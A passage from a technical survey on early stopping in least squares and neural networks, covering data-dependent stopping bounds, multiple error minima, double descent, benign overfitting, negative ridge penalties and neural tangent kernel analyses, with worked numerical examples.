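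Bellec and Tan (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification for iterative algorithms in linear models*, developed other estimates of the test error at each step. These cover gradient descent, accelerated solvers, and penalties that set some coefficients to zero. For normally distributed features, with about as many features as measurements, the error of the estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

### Bounds computed from the training data

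One can also stop at the iteration that minimises an upper bound on the test error, instead of an estimate of it. The bound can be far above the test error and still give a good stopping time, as long as its minimum is near the minimum of the test error.

Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*, use a bound on the average absolute error of predictions. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random signs, and for linear models it leads to the bound

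(1/n) Σ_j |y_j − x_jᵀw| + 2C‖w‖/√n

plus a constant that does not affect the stopping time. C² is an upper bound on the average squared length of a feature vector. The first term usually falls during training as the fit improves, and the second grows with the coefficients. The rule stops at the first minimum of the sum, which one can calculate from the singular values and the data without running gradient descent. It needs neither a validation set nor the noise level.

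The predicted steps were very close to the best ones on separate test data in three examples:

| Problem | Training examples | Features | Minimum of the bound | Minimum of the test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3s and 5s | 10,000 | 10 | 357 | 356 |
| Handwritten 0s and 1s | 10,000 | 10 | 415 | 418 |
| Simulated data, Pareto distribution | 16,384 | 256 | 45 | 46 |

For the handwritten digits, the features came from the last hidden layer of a trained network whose weights were then frozen, so only a linear model had to be fitted. Stopping early made little difference. For 3s and 5s, the average test error was 0.1166 at the best step and 0.1172 at convergence, about half a per cent higher. For 0s and 1s, the difference was 1.4 per cent. The minimum of the bound for 3s and 5s, including its constant, was 0.2138, almost twice the actual error.

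The rule fails when data are scarce. With 512 examples of the Pareto data instead of 16,384, it stopped at step 0. Hoang and colleagues report that it also stops almost immediately whenever features outnumber examples.

When the p features are independent with variance 1, C is at least √p, so each unit of coefficient length adds at least 2√(p/n) to the bound. In a large problem, a coefficient vector of length 1 changes the training predictions by at most about 1 + √(p/n) on average, so the first term cannot fall by more than that. When p exceeds n, the increase is always larger than the possible reduction, so the bound is lowest when the coefficients are zero, where the iterations start, however strong the signal is.

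## When the error curve has no single early minimum

A rule that stops at the first rise in the error, or soon after it, relies on the curve having one minimum, which the proof of semiconvergence doesn't guarantee. Each direction has its own best stopping time. For fixed inputs, the proof shows that the error falls until the earliest of these times and rises after the latest, but the two can be thousands of steps apart. On new inputs, the final rise may be tiny or may not happen.

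### Two minima in least squares

This example has 52 singular directions and a noise variance of 0.01. One strong direction has σ² = 1 and c² = 5. Fifty directions have σ² = 0.1 and contain no signal. The last is very weak, with σ² = 0.001, but holds most of the signal, with c² = 50. The table gives the expected reconstruction error of gradient flow in each group, the total, and the error in predicting the noise-free training outputs.

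| Time | Strong | Fifty without signal | Weak | Reconstruction error | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 5.05 |
| 2.5 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 49.8 | 50.0 | 0.12 |
| 22 | 0.01 | 3.95 | 47.9 | 51.8 | 0.45 |
| 1,800 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 8.3 | 13.3 | 0.52 |
| limit | 0.01 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 0.52 |

The reconstruction error has a minimum near t = 2.5, once gradient flow has fitted the strong direction. Noise then enters the fifty empty directions. It adds error fastest near t = 7, at 0.25 per unit of time, while fitting the weak direction removes only 0.10. By t = 22 most of that noise is in the guess, and the error falls again until about t = 1,800.

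Stopping at the first minimum reduces the error by 5 from its initial 55, whereas stopping at the second reduces it by almost 42. Even running to convergence is far better than stopping at the first minimum. A stopping rule that tolerates temporary increases would have to continue until t = 52, about twenty times as long as it takes to reach the first minimum, before the error fell below 50.0 again. With fewer than twenty empty directions, the noise never enters faster than the signal, and the curve flattens for a while instead of rising.

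The prediction error, by contrast, is lowest near t = 3, at 0.10, and ends five times higher. The weak direction has little effect on it because that direction's weight is only 0.001, while the noise in the other fifty directions is weighted a hundred times as heavily. It is therefore better to stop at the first minimum when predicting for inputs like the training inputs, and to continue to the second when estimating the coefficients.

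Deblurring problems that satisfy the Picard condition rarely look like this, since their largest coefficients don't lie in the weakest directions. Regression problems can.

Baldi and Chauvin (1991), in *Temporal evolution of generalization during learning in linear networks*, had already found that the validation error may have several minima of different depths. For linear networks with n inputs and n outputs, they found at most n minima and long but finite plateaus. Under some simple assumptions, sufficiently small initial weights guarantee a single minimum. The example above starts at zero and still has two minima, so small initial weights are not enough without those assumptions. Chauvin (1990), in *Generalization Dynamics in LMS Trained Linear Networks*, had predicted that the error might "weave" within a computable range during long training, and saw this in simulations of a speech-labelling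 task with both linear and nonlinear networks.

### Double descent over training time

Thirty years later, the same shape appeared in much larger networks. When Nakkiran and colleagues trained image classifiers on data with some wrong labels, the test error fell, rose and fell again during training, a pattern known as epoch-wise double descent. They conjectured that training time, like model size, controls the model's effective complexity. In *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, Heckel and Yilmaz proposed that the test error is a sum of U-shaped curves with minima at different times, which is the explanation that applies to the 52 directions.

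They proved this for linear regression with uncorrelated, normally distributed features and many more measurements than features. Their example has two features, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.15 and coefficients of 1.5 and 10. Each feature contributes 2.25 to the initial error, but the second has about 1/44 of the variance, so gradient descent fits it about 44 times more slowly. By their formula, the error curve has a bump only if the noise variance divided by the number of measurements exceeds about 0.7. When this ratio is 1, the error above the unavoidable noise falls from 4.5 to 2.82, rises to 2.88 and then falls to 1.69.

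Their remedy is to give each feature its own step size, so that all the curves reach their minima at the same step. Here, multiplying the second feature's step size by 44 does this and lowers the best error from 1.69 to 1.38. With the 52 directions, the ideal step sizes would be zero for the fifty empty ones, and the lowest reconstruction error would drop from 13.3 to 8.3. But the ideal step sizes depend on the true coefficients. Heckel and Yilmaz suggest tuning the step sizes instead, which is practical only when there are few of them.

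A neural network has a natural small set, one step size per layer. For a very wide network with two layers of weights, they proved an upper bound on the test error that again adds up falling and rising terms. A bump in an upper bound doesn't prove a bump in the error itself, so the experiments matter more:

| Network | Data | Change that removed the double descent |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers | Simulated, linear, no noise | Step size of the second layer cut from 0.00008 to 0.000001 |
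| Five-layer convolutional | CIFAR-10 images, 20% random labels | Smaller step size for the last layer |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 images, 20% random labels | Smaller step size for the later half of the layers |

In the first two networks, the change also lowered the best early-stopped error. For the five-layer network, they computed the singular values of the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, which plays the role of X. The large singular values belonged mostly to the last layer, so that layer learned fastest, as the explanation requires. They also found that the variance of this network's predictions grew throughout training. This is evidence against applying the usual explanation for double descent in model size, in which the variance rises and then falls.

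The evidence is good but not conclusive. Changing the relative speed of the layers also changes which solution the network reaches, so the improvement could have more than one cause. The simulated data also contained no noise, so fitted label noise cannot explain the rise in that experiment, although it causes the rise in the linear formula.

### When the late rise is small

In other problems the error does have a single early minimum, but missing it costs almost nothing. The model of Advani and Saxe, with independent features and random coefficients of equal variance, makes clear when this happens. Let α be the number of measurements per coefficient and γ the noise variance divided by the variance of a coefficient. For large problems and a zero start, the test error at time t, in units of the coefficient variance, is

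∫ ρ(s) [exp(−2st) + (γ/s)(1 − exp(−st))²] ds + γ

This is the earlier sum over directions, written as an average over the squared singular values s. Their density ρ is the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which describes the spectrum of large random matrices. It extends from (√α − 1)² to (√α + 1)². When there are fewer measurements than coefficients, a share 1 − α of the values is also exactly zero.

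At convergence, the integral simplifies. With more measurements than coefficients, the error above the unavoidable noise is γ/(α − 1). With fewer, it is 1 − α from the signal in the frozen directions plus γα/(1 − α) from the noise. The next table compares the error at convergence with the error under the best ridge penalty, using γ = 0.2 as in the paper's main plots. In the paper's calculations, stopping at the best time gave an error within 3 per cent of that ridge error.

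| Measurements per coefficient | Smallest nonzero σ² | Test error, best ridge | Test error, convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 1.118 | 1.122 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.60 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.56 | unbounded |
| 1.1 | 0.002 | 0.52 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 0.2217 | 0.2222 |

The late rise in test error is largest at α = 1, where the singular values extend to zero, but it is serious only in a fairly narrow band around that point. Running to convergence raises the test error by at most about 10 per cent with half as many measurements as coefficients, and by at most about 15 per cent with twice as many.

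A small late rise doesn't mean the fit is good, though. In this model, predicting zero for every input gives an error of 1.2. With a tenth as many measurements as coefficients, the best method only reduces the error to 1.118, because the estimate never changes in nine-tenths of the directions. The late rise is small there partly because the solver recovers so little of the true coefficients.

In 2017 Advani and Saxe also ran simulations to see whether nonlinear networks behave this way. A fixed "teacher" network with 15 inputs and 30 hidden units generated 300 training examples, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. A "student" network with 1 to 16,326 hidden units learned from these examples. The first simulations trained only the student's output weights, so the problem was still least squares, on random nonlinear features. Averaged over 50 runs, the late rise in test error was largest near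 300 hidden units, where the number of trainable weights equals the number of examples.

When training stopped at the best time, the largest student network had the lowest test error, even though it had 54 times as many hidden units as examples. After very long training, the best size was only about 60 hidden units. The benefit of stopping early also depended on the noise level, and at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 the largest networks gained almost nothing from it.

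When both layers learned, the late rise was largest in networks with about 300 weights in total, or roughly 19 hidden units. Unlike in the linear theory, the error at that size levelled off instead of growing without limit. Networks trained to tell 1,024 handwritten 7s and 9s apart showed the same pattern more faintly, partly because they trained for 5,000 epochs and the others for at least 75,000. All of these networks had a single hidden layer, so the results are early evidence about small models.

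### Benign overfitting

The features in that model all have the same variance. Benign overfitting can occur when a few features have high variance and very many have low variance, because the low-variance features fit the noise but have very little effect on new predictions.

Gradient descent from zero converges to the shortest coefficient vector that interpolates the data, which is

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

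Split the columns of X into the strong features, A, and the weak ones, B, so that XXᵀ = AAᵀ + BBᵀ. Each entry of BBᵀ is the inner product of two measurements' weak features. With enough weak features, different measurements are almost perpendicular in them, and the diagonal entries are all close to T, the sum of the weak features' variances. BBᵀ is then nearly T times the identity matrix, and the coefficients of the strong features are nearly

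Aᵀ(AAᵀ + T·I)⁻¹y

This is the ridge solution with penalty T, even though the solver has no explicit penalty.

Suppose there are 1,000 measurements with noise variance 1, one strong feature with variance 1 and coefficient 1, and 100,000 useless features with variance 0.0001 each, so T = 10. The strong feature's squared column length is about 1,000, so its coefficient converges to 1,000/1,010, or 99 per cent of its true value. The noise goes almost entirely into the useless coefficients. Their squared length reaches about 1,000/10 = 100, so the reconstruction error ends at about 100 times its starting value. But because each useless feature has a variance of only 0.0001, these coefficients add only 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 to the test error. The test error is about 1.001 at the best stopping time and 1.011 at convergence.

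This example breaks the condition that new inputs vary in the same way as the training inputs. Along a typical weak singular direction, σ² is about 10, or 0.01 per measurement, but the variance of new inputs along the same direction is only 0.0001. A sample of 1,000 measurements covers only 1,000 combinations of the 100,000 useless features, and each combination varies a hundred times more in the sample than in new inputs. Semiconvergence still happens and is severe in the coefficients, but the test error rises by only about 1 per cent.

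Wu and colleagues quote a general bound, due to Tsigler and Bartlett, that shows when this works. Let s_i be the variance of feature i in descending order, w_i its true coefficient, k the number of strong features, and T and S the sums of s_i and s_i² over the weak ones. With an explicit ridge penalty λ, which may be zero, the test error above the unavoidable noise is at most a constant times

((λ + T)/n)² Σ_{i≤k} w_i²/s_i + Σ_{i>k} s_i w_i² + τ²(k/n + nS/(λ + T)²)

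The first term is the shrinkage of the strong coefficients, the second is the signal lost in the weak features, and the third is the noise, spread over both groups. In the example with λ = 0, the three terms are 0.0001, 0 and 0.011. A matching lower bound holds under somewhat different conditions, so these terms determine the error.

In the bound, features count as weak from the point where λ + T is at least a constant times n times the largest remaining variance. Benign overfitting therefore needs a long tail of features with similar variances. If the variances fall as 1/i², those beyond the k-th add up to only about 1/k, and k has to be of order n before the remaining features count as weak. The noise term then doesn't shrink as n grows, and stopping early remains worthwhile.

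*Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a solver runs past its best stopping time. It analyses kernel regression, including gradient flow, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, with a sample size that grows as a power of d. The features then fall into blocks by polynomial degree. The block of degree k has roughly d^k features, each with a variance of order d^−k, so every block has a similar total variance. With 100 dimensions and 1,000 measurements, the 100 linear features are strong and the roughly 5,000 quadratic ones belong to the tail.

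How the error behaves after the optimal stopping time depends on how smooth the signal is. For rough signals, the error stays at the best possible order of magnitude until interpolation. Large image classifiers likewise often do well without early stopping. For signals smoother than a certain threshold, the error exceeds the best possible order by a power of d over some stretch before interpolation. A smooth signal can be estimated very accurately, so fitting even a little noise can increase the error by a large factor. These results ignore constant factors, so the error may still double while keeping the same order.

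### Zero and negative penalties

The hidden penalty T can also be too large. A negative ridge penalty λ can correct this by subtracting from T, and it makes the filter factors σ_i²/(σ_i² + λ) larger than 1.

For fixed inputs, raising the filter factor f above 1 never helps. The error along a direction is a multiple of (1 − f)² from the missing signal plus a multiple of f² from the noise, and both terms grow as f rises above 1. If there is any noise, some positive penalty is always better than none.

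With new inputs, the errors along different directions no longer contribute separately. Let b be the part of w* in the frozen directions, which training never recovers, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of new inputs. The squared error then contains the product

2 exp(−tσ_i²) c_i v_iᵀΣb

In the fixed-input proof, the approximation error eventually falls as exp(−2tσ_i²), too fast to keep up with the noise error, whose growth slows only as exp(−tσ_i²). The new product shrinks at the slower rate as well, so either side can win. If

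c_i v_iᵀΣb > τ² v_iᵀΣv_i/σ_i²

holds for the slowest direction, the test error is still falling as the solver converges. The fixed-input proof needs perpendicular directions to contribute separately to the error, and that is the condition that fails. Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints*, makes the same comparison for each filter factor: raising it above 1 helps when its coupling to the missing signal exceeds the cost in noise.

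In the example with 100,000 useless features, the best penalty is about +20 when the noise variance is 1. It turns negative once the noise variance drops below about 0.01. The next table uses a noise variance of 0.001.

| Method | Test error above the unavoidable noise |
|---|---|
| Convergence, no penalty | 0.00011 |
| Best stopping time | 0.00010 |
| Ridge with λ = −4 | 0.00006 |

Early stopping with small steps cannot make the correction, because its filter factors never exceed 1. Stopping at the best time still gives slightly lower test error here than running to convergence, so the fact that the best penalty is negative doesn't by itself mean that one should train to the end.

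*On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) shows that, in a related setting, the best penalty is the usual value, pτ²/‖w*‖² for p coefficients, minus the hidden penalty. It is therefore zero or negative when the hidden penalty is large enough. In the example, this formula would give a penalty close to −10, but the best value is only −4 because the useless features add extra noise, which a negative penalty magnifies.

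Ridge also magnifies in the wrong places. At λ = −4 it raises the filter factor of the strong direction by 0.4 per cent and those of the weak directions by about 67 per cent. It cannot cancel the hidden penalty completely either, because λ has to stay above minus the smallest σ², which is about 8 here. Zhao's solution is to combine a negative penalty −ν with early stopping. The filter factor of gradient flow is then

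σ_i²/(σ_i² − ν) · (1 − exp(−(σ_i² − ν)t))

This quantity stays finite at any finite time, even where σ_i² equals ν, so ν can be as large as necessary. The quantity exceeds 1 only for the directions with the largest singular values, and the stopping time determines how many directions that includes. In a model like the example, with several equally strong features, Zhao proved that the stopped solver can beat every permitted negative ridge penalty by a factor that grows as a power of the ratio between the strong and weak variances. The solver has two settings, and Zhao chooses both on a validation set.

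A negative penalty can also be best on real data. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) cites experiments by Kobak and colleagues that found this, and says the effect occurs in high-dimensional problems with a moderate signal-to-noise ratio. In *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, Wu and Xu (2020) derived the exact test error of ridge regression in large problems with more features than measurements, and their result accounts for these cases. They also found some two-layer networks for which the best penalty was zero or negative.

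## How the argument carries over to neural networks

A neural network's predictions are not linear in its weights, so the network has no fixed data matrix or singular values. But if training changes the weights only slightly, a linear approximation stays accurate and the least-squares theory applies. In real networks, the weights often change more than that, and the error curves can then have other causes.

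### Linearising a network

Let f(x; θ) be a network's prediction for input x when its weights are θ, and let θ_0 be the starting weights. For small changes in the weights,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + g(x)ᵀ(θ − θ_0)

where g(x) is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights at the start. Let J, the Jacobian, be the matrix whose rows are the gradients for the n training inputs, and let f_0 be the starting predictions for those inputs. The squared loss is then approximately

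½‖(y − f_0) − J(θ − θ_0)‖²

This is a least-squares problem with data matrix J, data y − f_0 and coefficients θ − θ_0, which start at zero. Gradient flow therefore moves the predictions along each direction u_i a fraction 1 − exp(−tσ_i²) of the way from their starting values to the data. The σ_i are now the singular values of J.

The σ_i² are also the eigenvalues of the n-by-n matrix JJᵀ. Each entry is the inner product of the gradients for two inputs, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the prediction for the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named this function of two inputs the neural tangent kernel.

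A neural network's starting weights are random, so its starting predictions are too. The effect of this randomness on the training inputs fades as the fit proceeds, but some of it can remain on new inputs, just as the part of a starting guess that the data matrix maps to zero remains in least squares.

### Why width matters

The approximation requires J to stay nearly constant during training. A toy network shows why this happens when there are many hidden units. Let the prediction be

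f(x) = (a_1b_1 + … + a_mb_m)x/√m

and train it on a single example with x = 1 and y = 3. Every weight starts at 1 or −1, with signs such that half the products a_ib_i are 1 and half are −1, so the first prediction is zero. The kernel starts at 2, and solving the gradient-flow equations shows that it ends at 2√(1 + 9/m). It therefore grows by 80 per cent with 4 hidden units, 4.4 per cent with 100 and 0.045 per cent with 10,000. In the widest of these networks, each product has to change by only 0.03 on average.

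Jacot and colleagues proved more generally that, for networks with smooth activation functions, as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a fixed function and stays constant over any fixed training time. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists further assumptions behind the theory, including extra scaling factors in the network, infinitesimal steps and weights that barely move (lazy training). The factor 1/√m in the toy network is one of these scaling factors, and changing it has large effects.

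*Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) notes that the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel determines how quickly the network approaches its final fit. Training converges fastest along the directions with the largest eigenvalues, which Jacot and colleagues gave as a theoretical motivation for early stopping.

### Smooth functions first

Training fits the directions with large eigenvalues first, and these usually correspond to functions that vary slowly with the input. This tendency to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones is called spectral bias.

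One can calculate it for inputs spread evenly around a circle. Take a very wide network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which output the larger of their input and zero, and no bias terms. If both layers learn, the kernel formula of Jacot and colleagues gives, for two inputs separated by an angle φ between 0 and π,

[2(π − φ)cos φ + sin φ]/(2π)

The kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs, so its singular directions are sines and cosines around the circle, and its eigenvalues are proportional to its Fourier coefficients as a function of that angle. The table gives the fitting time for waves of different frequencies.

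| Cycles around the circle | Fitting time, relative to 2 cycles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 24 |
| 8 | 46 |
| 10 | 74 |

For high frequencies, the time grows roughly as the square of the frequency. Odd frequencies above 1 are missing from the table because their eigenvalues are zero, so this network can never learn them. Adding bias terms removes this restriction.

Random labels contain all frequencies equally. With 1,000 training inputs, a constant and the waves in the table account for 13 of the 1,000 directions, so on average they contain 1.3 per cent of the squared noise. The network fits a target made up of these waves almost completely before it fits most of the noise. If the target oscillates rapidly, the network learns it late, and early stopping helps much less.

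### The deep image prior

The closest neural-network analogue of semiconvergence in deblurring is the deep image prior, which Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky introduced in 2018. It starts with an untrained convolutional network and a fixed random input, and gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to make its output match one noisy picture. The output comes to resemble the clean picture before it reproduces the noise, so stopping between these two stages removes much of the noise.

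In the linearised version, every pixel is a measurement, and J describes how each weight affects each pixel. Let q_i be the coordinate along u_i of the difference between the clean picture and the network's first output. If the noise has variance τ² in each pixel, the expected squared error against the clean picture is

Σ_i [q_i² exp(−2tσ_i²) + τ²(1 − exp(−tσ_i²))²]

This is the formula for the error in predicting noise-free training outputs, so the earlier proof of semiconvergence applies unchanged. The denoised picture consists of predictions for the training inputs, so the complications of new inputs do not arise.

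Suppose that 5 per cent of the directions contain nearly all of the picture and have much larger singular values than the rest. If training stops once the network has fitted those directions, about 5 per cent of the squared noise remains, and a typical pixel error falls from 25 brightness levels to about 5.6. Training to convergence restores the original noise but does not magnify it, as it would in deblurring.

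This works better when more of the picture lies along the large singular directions, and that share depends on the network's architecture. The formula is also only a guide, because the weights of a practical network can move far from their starting values over thousands of steps.

### Robustness to wrong labels

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) proved in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* that an early-stopped classification network can recover the correct labels of mislabelled examples.

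Suppose a training set has 100 identical inputs whose true label is 1, but ten of them carry the wrong label −1. All the inputs have the same gradient, so J has 100 identical rows and only one nonzero singular value. The network can fit only the average label, 0.8, which is still closer to 1 than to −1. If the inputs instead differ slightly, so that their gradients differ by 1 per cent of their length in unrelated directions, the network can fit each label separately. But the squared singular values for the directions that separate the labels are about a millionth of the largest one, so fitting the wrong labels takes about a million times as long as fitting the average.

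The theorem covers K such clusters and makes these assumptions:

- The inputs have length 1, and each lies within a small distance ε_0 of its cluster's centre. The clusters have roughly equal numbers of examples.
- All the inputs in a cluster have the same true label. Labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and those of different classes differ by at least δ.
- In each cluster, at most a fraction δ/8 of the labels are wrong.
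- The network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation function. Training changes only the first layer, by gradient descent on the squared loss from random normal weights.
- The number of hidden units is at least a constant times K²‖C‖⁴/λ⁴, and ε_0 is at most a constant times δλ²/K². Here C is the matrix of cluster centres and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel matrix for those centres.

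After a number of steps proportional to ‖C‖²/λ, with high probability, the prediction for every input within ε_0 of a centre is closest to that input's true label. This includes the mislabelled training examples. Neither the required width nor the number of steps grows with the number of examples.

The limit on wrong labels is strict when there are many classes. Ten classes with evenly spaced labels have δ = 2/9, so the theorem allows at most 2.8 per cent wrong labels, far fewer than networks tolerated in the paper's experiments. This is partly because the labels lie on a line, where averaging a correct label with wrong ones can give a value near a third class. Networks with one output per class avoid this problem.

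Li and colleagues checked the assumption about the singular values on a network with about 270,000 weights, using 10,000 pictures of aeroplanes and cars. Only 10 to 20 singular values of the Jacobian exceeded a tenth of the largest, both before and after training.

They also proved that fitting two inputs within ε_0 of each other, with labels at least δ apart, requires moving the weights a distance of at least order δ/ε_0. An overfitted network therefore lies far from its starting weights if the clusters are tight. The results show that stopping at the prescribed time is safe, but not how much harm further training does.

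### The best stopping time for a power-law spectrum

Many real datasets have feature variances that decay as a power law. Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, studied a linear model with this property. The model also describes very wide networks with fixed features. The variance of feature i is proportional to i^{−(1+q)}, with q > 0, and the true coefficients are random with equal variance. In the main analysis, the labels contain no noise. Instead, random disturbances with variance 2/β per unit of time are added to the learned coefficients during training to roughly imitate stochastic gradient descent.

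Kramp and colleagues found that the test error is lowest at about

t = (β/2) · q/(1 + q)

For q = 0.5 and β = 10, this gives t = 1.7. The formula contains neither the number of measurements n nor the number of features.

This explanation assumes coefficients of variance 1 and ignores the interactions between directions, as the derivation of the formula does. Along a direction where new inputs have variance s_i, the test error from missing signal falls at the rate 2σ_i²s_i exp(−2tσ_i²), and the error from the disturbances grows at the rate (2s_i/β) exp(−2tσ_i²). The rates differ only in the factors σ_i² and 1/β, so the error falls throughout along directions with σ_i² above 1/β and rises throughout along the others. The strong directions, those with large σ_i², are fitted first. After that, the weak ones dominate the change in error and the total rises. At time t, the directions still being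 fitted have σ_i² of about 1/t or less, whatever the sample size, so the total error starts to rise when t is of order β.

Ordinary label noise behaves similarly in this model. If the coefficients have variance v and the label noise has variance τ², the best stopping time for gradient flow is close to t = v/τ², which also does not depend on n. Reaching that time still takes more steps as n grows, because the largest permitted step size shrinks.

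### Kernels that need no early stopping

The test error of a linearised network does not always rise late in training. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, found the exact boundary between the cases with and without a late rise for a classification problem with labels of 1 and −1. A fraction ε of the training labels is random, and the others follow a linear rule. The number of measurements and the input dimension are both large and grow in proportion.

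For the kernels they studied, JJᵀ then behaves like a linear kernel plus a multiple of the identity matrix. The identity part lets the network fit each label separately with almost no effect on new inputs, like the many weak features in benign overfitting. Let b be its size relative to the linear part. It acts as a hidden ridge penalty, and early stopping lowers the test error exactly when

b < π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1

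The right-hand side is the ideal ridge penalty for this problem. The penalty is 0.94 with 10 per cent random labels and 5.3 with 50 per cent, so a given kernel needs early stopping once the labels are noisy enough. If b exceeds the ideal penalty, the test error falls until interpolation but ends higher than it would with a better kernel. If b equals the ideal penalty, the interpolating solution has the lowest test error of any kernel in the family at any stopping time.

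The boundary does not depend on the number of measurements per input dimension, but the benefit of early stopping does. That benefit can be small. For a kernel with b = 1.9, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found that early stopping reduced classification error by around 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points in the region where it helps.

### When the features change

All these results assume a fixed kernel. In the toy network, if we replace the factor 1/√m with 1/m, adding hidden units no longer limits how much the kernel changes. Each product now has to change by 3 on average, so the kernel grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, however many hidden units there are. With this scaling, hidden units can change what they respond to, which researchers call feature learning.

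In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) followed a network of this kind through training. The network has m hidden units, and its prediction is the average of their responses, each multiplied by a second-layer weight. The inputs are random vectors in d dimensions, and each label depends on the input's component along a single direction, plus noise. To predict well, the hidden units' weight vectors have to turn towards this direction. They let n, d and m grow with n/(md) fixed, and measure time on a scale d times that of t in the earlier formulas.

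If the second-layer weights start at a size that does not depend on m, training has three stages:

| Time | Second-layer weights | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Order 1 | Falls | Falls with it |
| Between 1 and m | Grow slowly | Falls slowly | Roughly constant |
| Order m and later | Reach order √m | Falls to zero | Rises |

Overfitting comes late because fitting noise requires large second-layer weights. Their average size must be at least of order τ√(n/d), by a bound on the network's capacity. With n/(md) fixed, this minimum is of order √m, and the weights take a time of order m to grow that large.

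In the third stage the hidden units also turn away from the useful direction, until their alignment with it is only of order 1/√m. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning. The large second-layer weights compensate for the weak alignment, so the network keeps the linear part of what it learned and loses the rest. In one of their examples, the noise variance is 0.09 and the target has the same form as a hidden unit. Their formulas for very large networks imply that the test error falls to about 0.09 and then rises to between 0.26 and 0.30. This is still well below the error of 1.16 from predicting zero, so the network keeps much of its fit.

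If the second-layer weights instead start at order √m, the network first behaves as the linearised theory describes. It quickly learns the best linear approximation to the target, then fits noise, and never aligns its hidden units with the useful direction. The starting scale therefore determines whether the network learns any features that early stopping could preserve.

The evidence for these time scales is strong but not a full proof. Montanari and Urbani derived them with a method from statistical physics, after replacing the network's errors with Gaussian random functions that have the same mean and covariance. The resulting curves closely matched simulations of actual two-layer networks. The rigorous result is only that the gap between test and training error stays small for times much shorter than m^{1/4}, which is 10 for a network with m = 10,000 hidden units. In the physics calculation,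 overfitting in such a network occurs at times of order 10,000.

Feature unlearning can also happen without overfitting. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) studies a similar network that receives fresh data at every step. Let *R* be the alignment of the hidden units with the useful direction, and let *a* be the second-layer weight. In a very wide network, the linear part of the output is proportional to *aR* and the quadratic part to *aR*². If the target's quadratic part has the opposite sign from the one the hidden units produce, training can remove the output's quadratic part by increasing *a* and shrinking *R* while *aR* stays the same. The alignment then tends to zero while the test error continues to fall.

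Imai and colleagues proved that this occurs when the leading nonlinear parts of the target and network conflict in this way, or when the network has a low-order nonlinear part that the target lacks. The second-layer weights must also start in a range that leads to unlearning. The proof assumes that the alignment changes much faster than the second-layer weights, an assumption that simulations support. It also assumes that all second-layer weights start at the same positive value. With mixed signs, some hidden units could supply a quadratic part of the right sign.

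### What the theories predict for larger networks

With fresh data, the effect of size depends on which layers learn. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, trained networks on the outputs of a smaller "teacher" network with M hidden units, using each example once. When only the first layer of a network with sigmoidal units learned, each surplus unit picked up noise. For small step sizes η and noise variance τ², the final error was about

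(τ²η/2π)(L + M/√3)

where L is the number of surplus units. With a teacher of 4 units, a network of 12 units ends with about 4.5 times the error of a network of 4. When both layers learned, the final error stayed constant or fell as the network grew.

The next table compares this with the other theories.

| Theory | What grows | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Jacot and colleagues | Width | The kernel approaches a limit, and so does the course of training |
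| Li and colleagues | Width above a minimum | The safe stopping time stays the same |
| Kramp and colleagues | Number of features | The best stopping time stays the same |
| Montanari and Urbani | Width and data together | Overfitting starts later, in proportion to width |
| Goldt and colleagues | Hidden units, with fresh data | The final error rises if only the first layer learns, and otherwise stays constant or falls |

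The predictions differ partly because "larger" has several meanings. Montanari and Urbani keep n/(md) fixed, so for a given input dimension, doubling the network's width also doubles the number of examples. Their result therefore does not show that widening a network delays overfitting on a fixed dataset. In the model of Kramp and colleagues, each added feature also adds a coefficient to the target. They describe more parameters as helpful, but in their formula the lowest error rises slightly with the number of features, because there is more to learn. In the linear model of Advani and Saxe, the late rise depends on the ratio of measurements to coefficients and is worst when the two are equal.

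None of these theories covers a deep network that learns its features from a fixed, noisy dataset. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová point out that existing analyses of feature learning with label noise concern shallow networks and predict that test error rises late in training. They find almost no such rise in their larger, deeper image classifiers.

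## What experiments on neural networks show

Theories of shallow networks predict that test error rises late in training, but experiments on deeper networks give mixed results. A U-shaped error curve supports the claim that test error has a minimum before training ends. Two further claims each need separate evidence: that stopping at this minimum gives a better network than alternatives such as a penalty or more data, and that singular values explain the minimum. The curve does not support either of these, because a change in step size or in the training data could also produce it.

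### Early experiments

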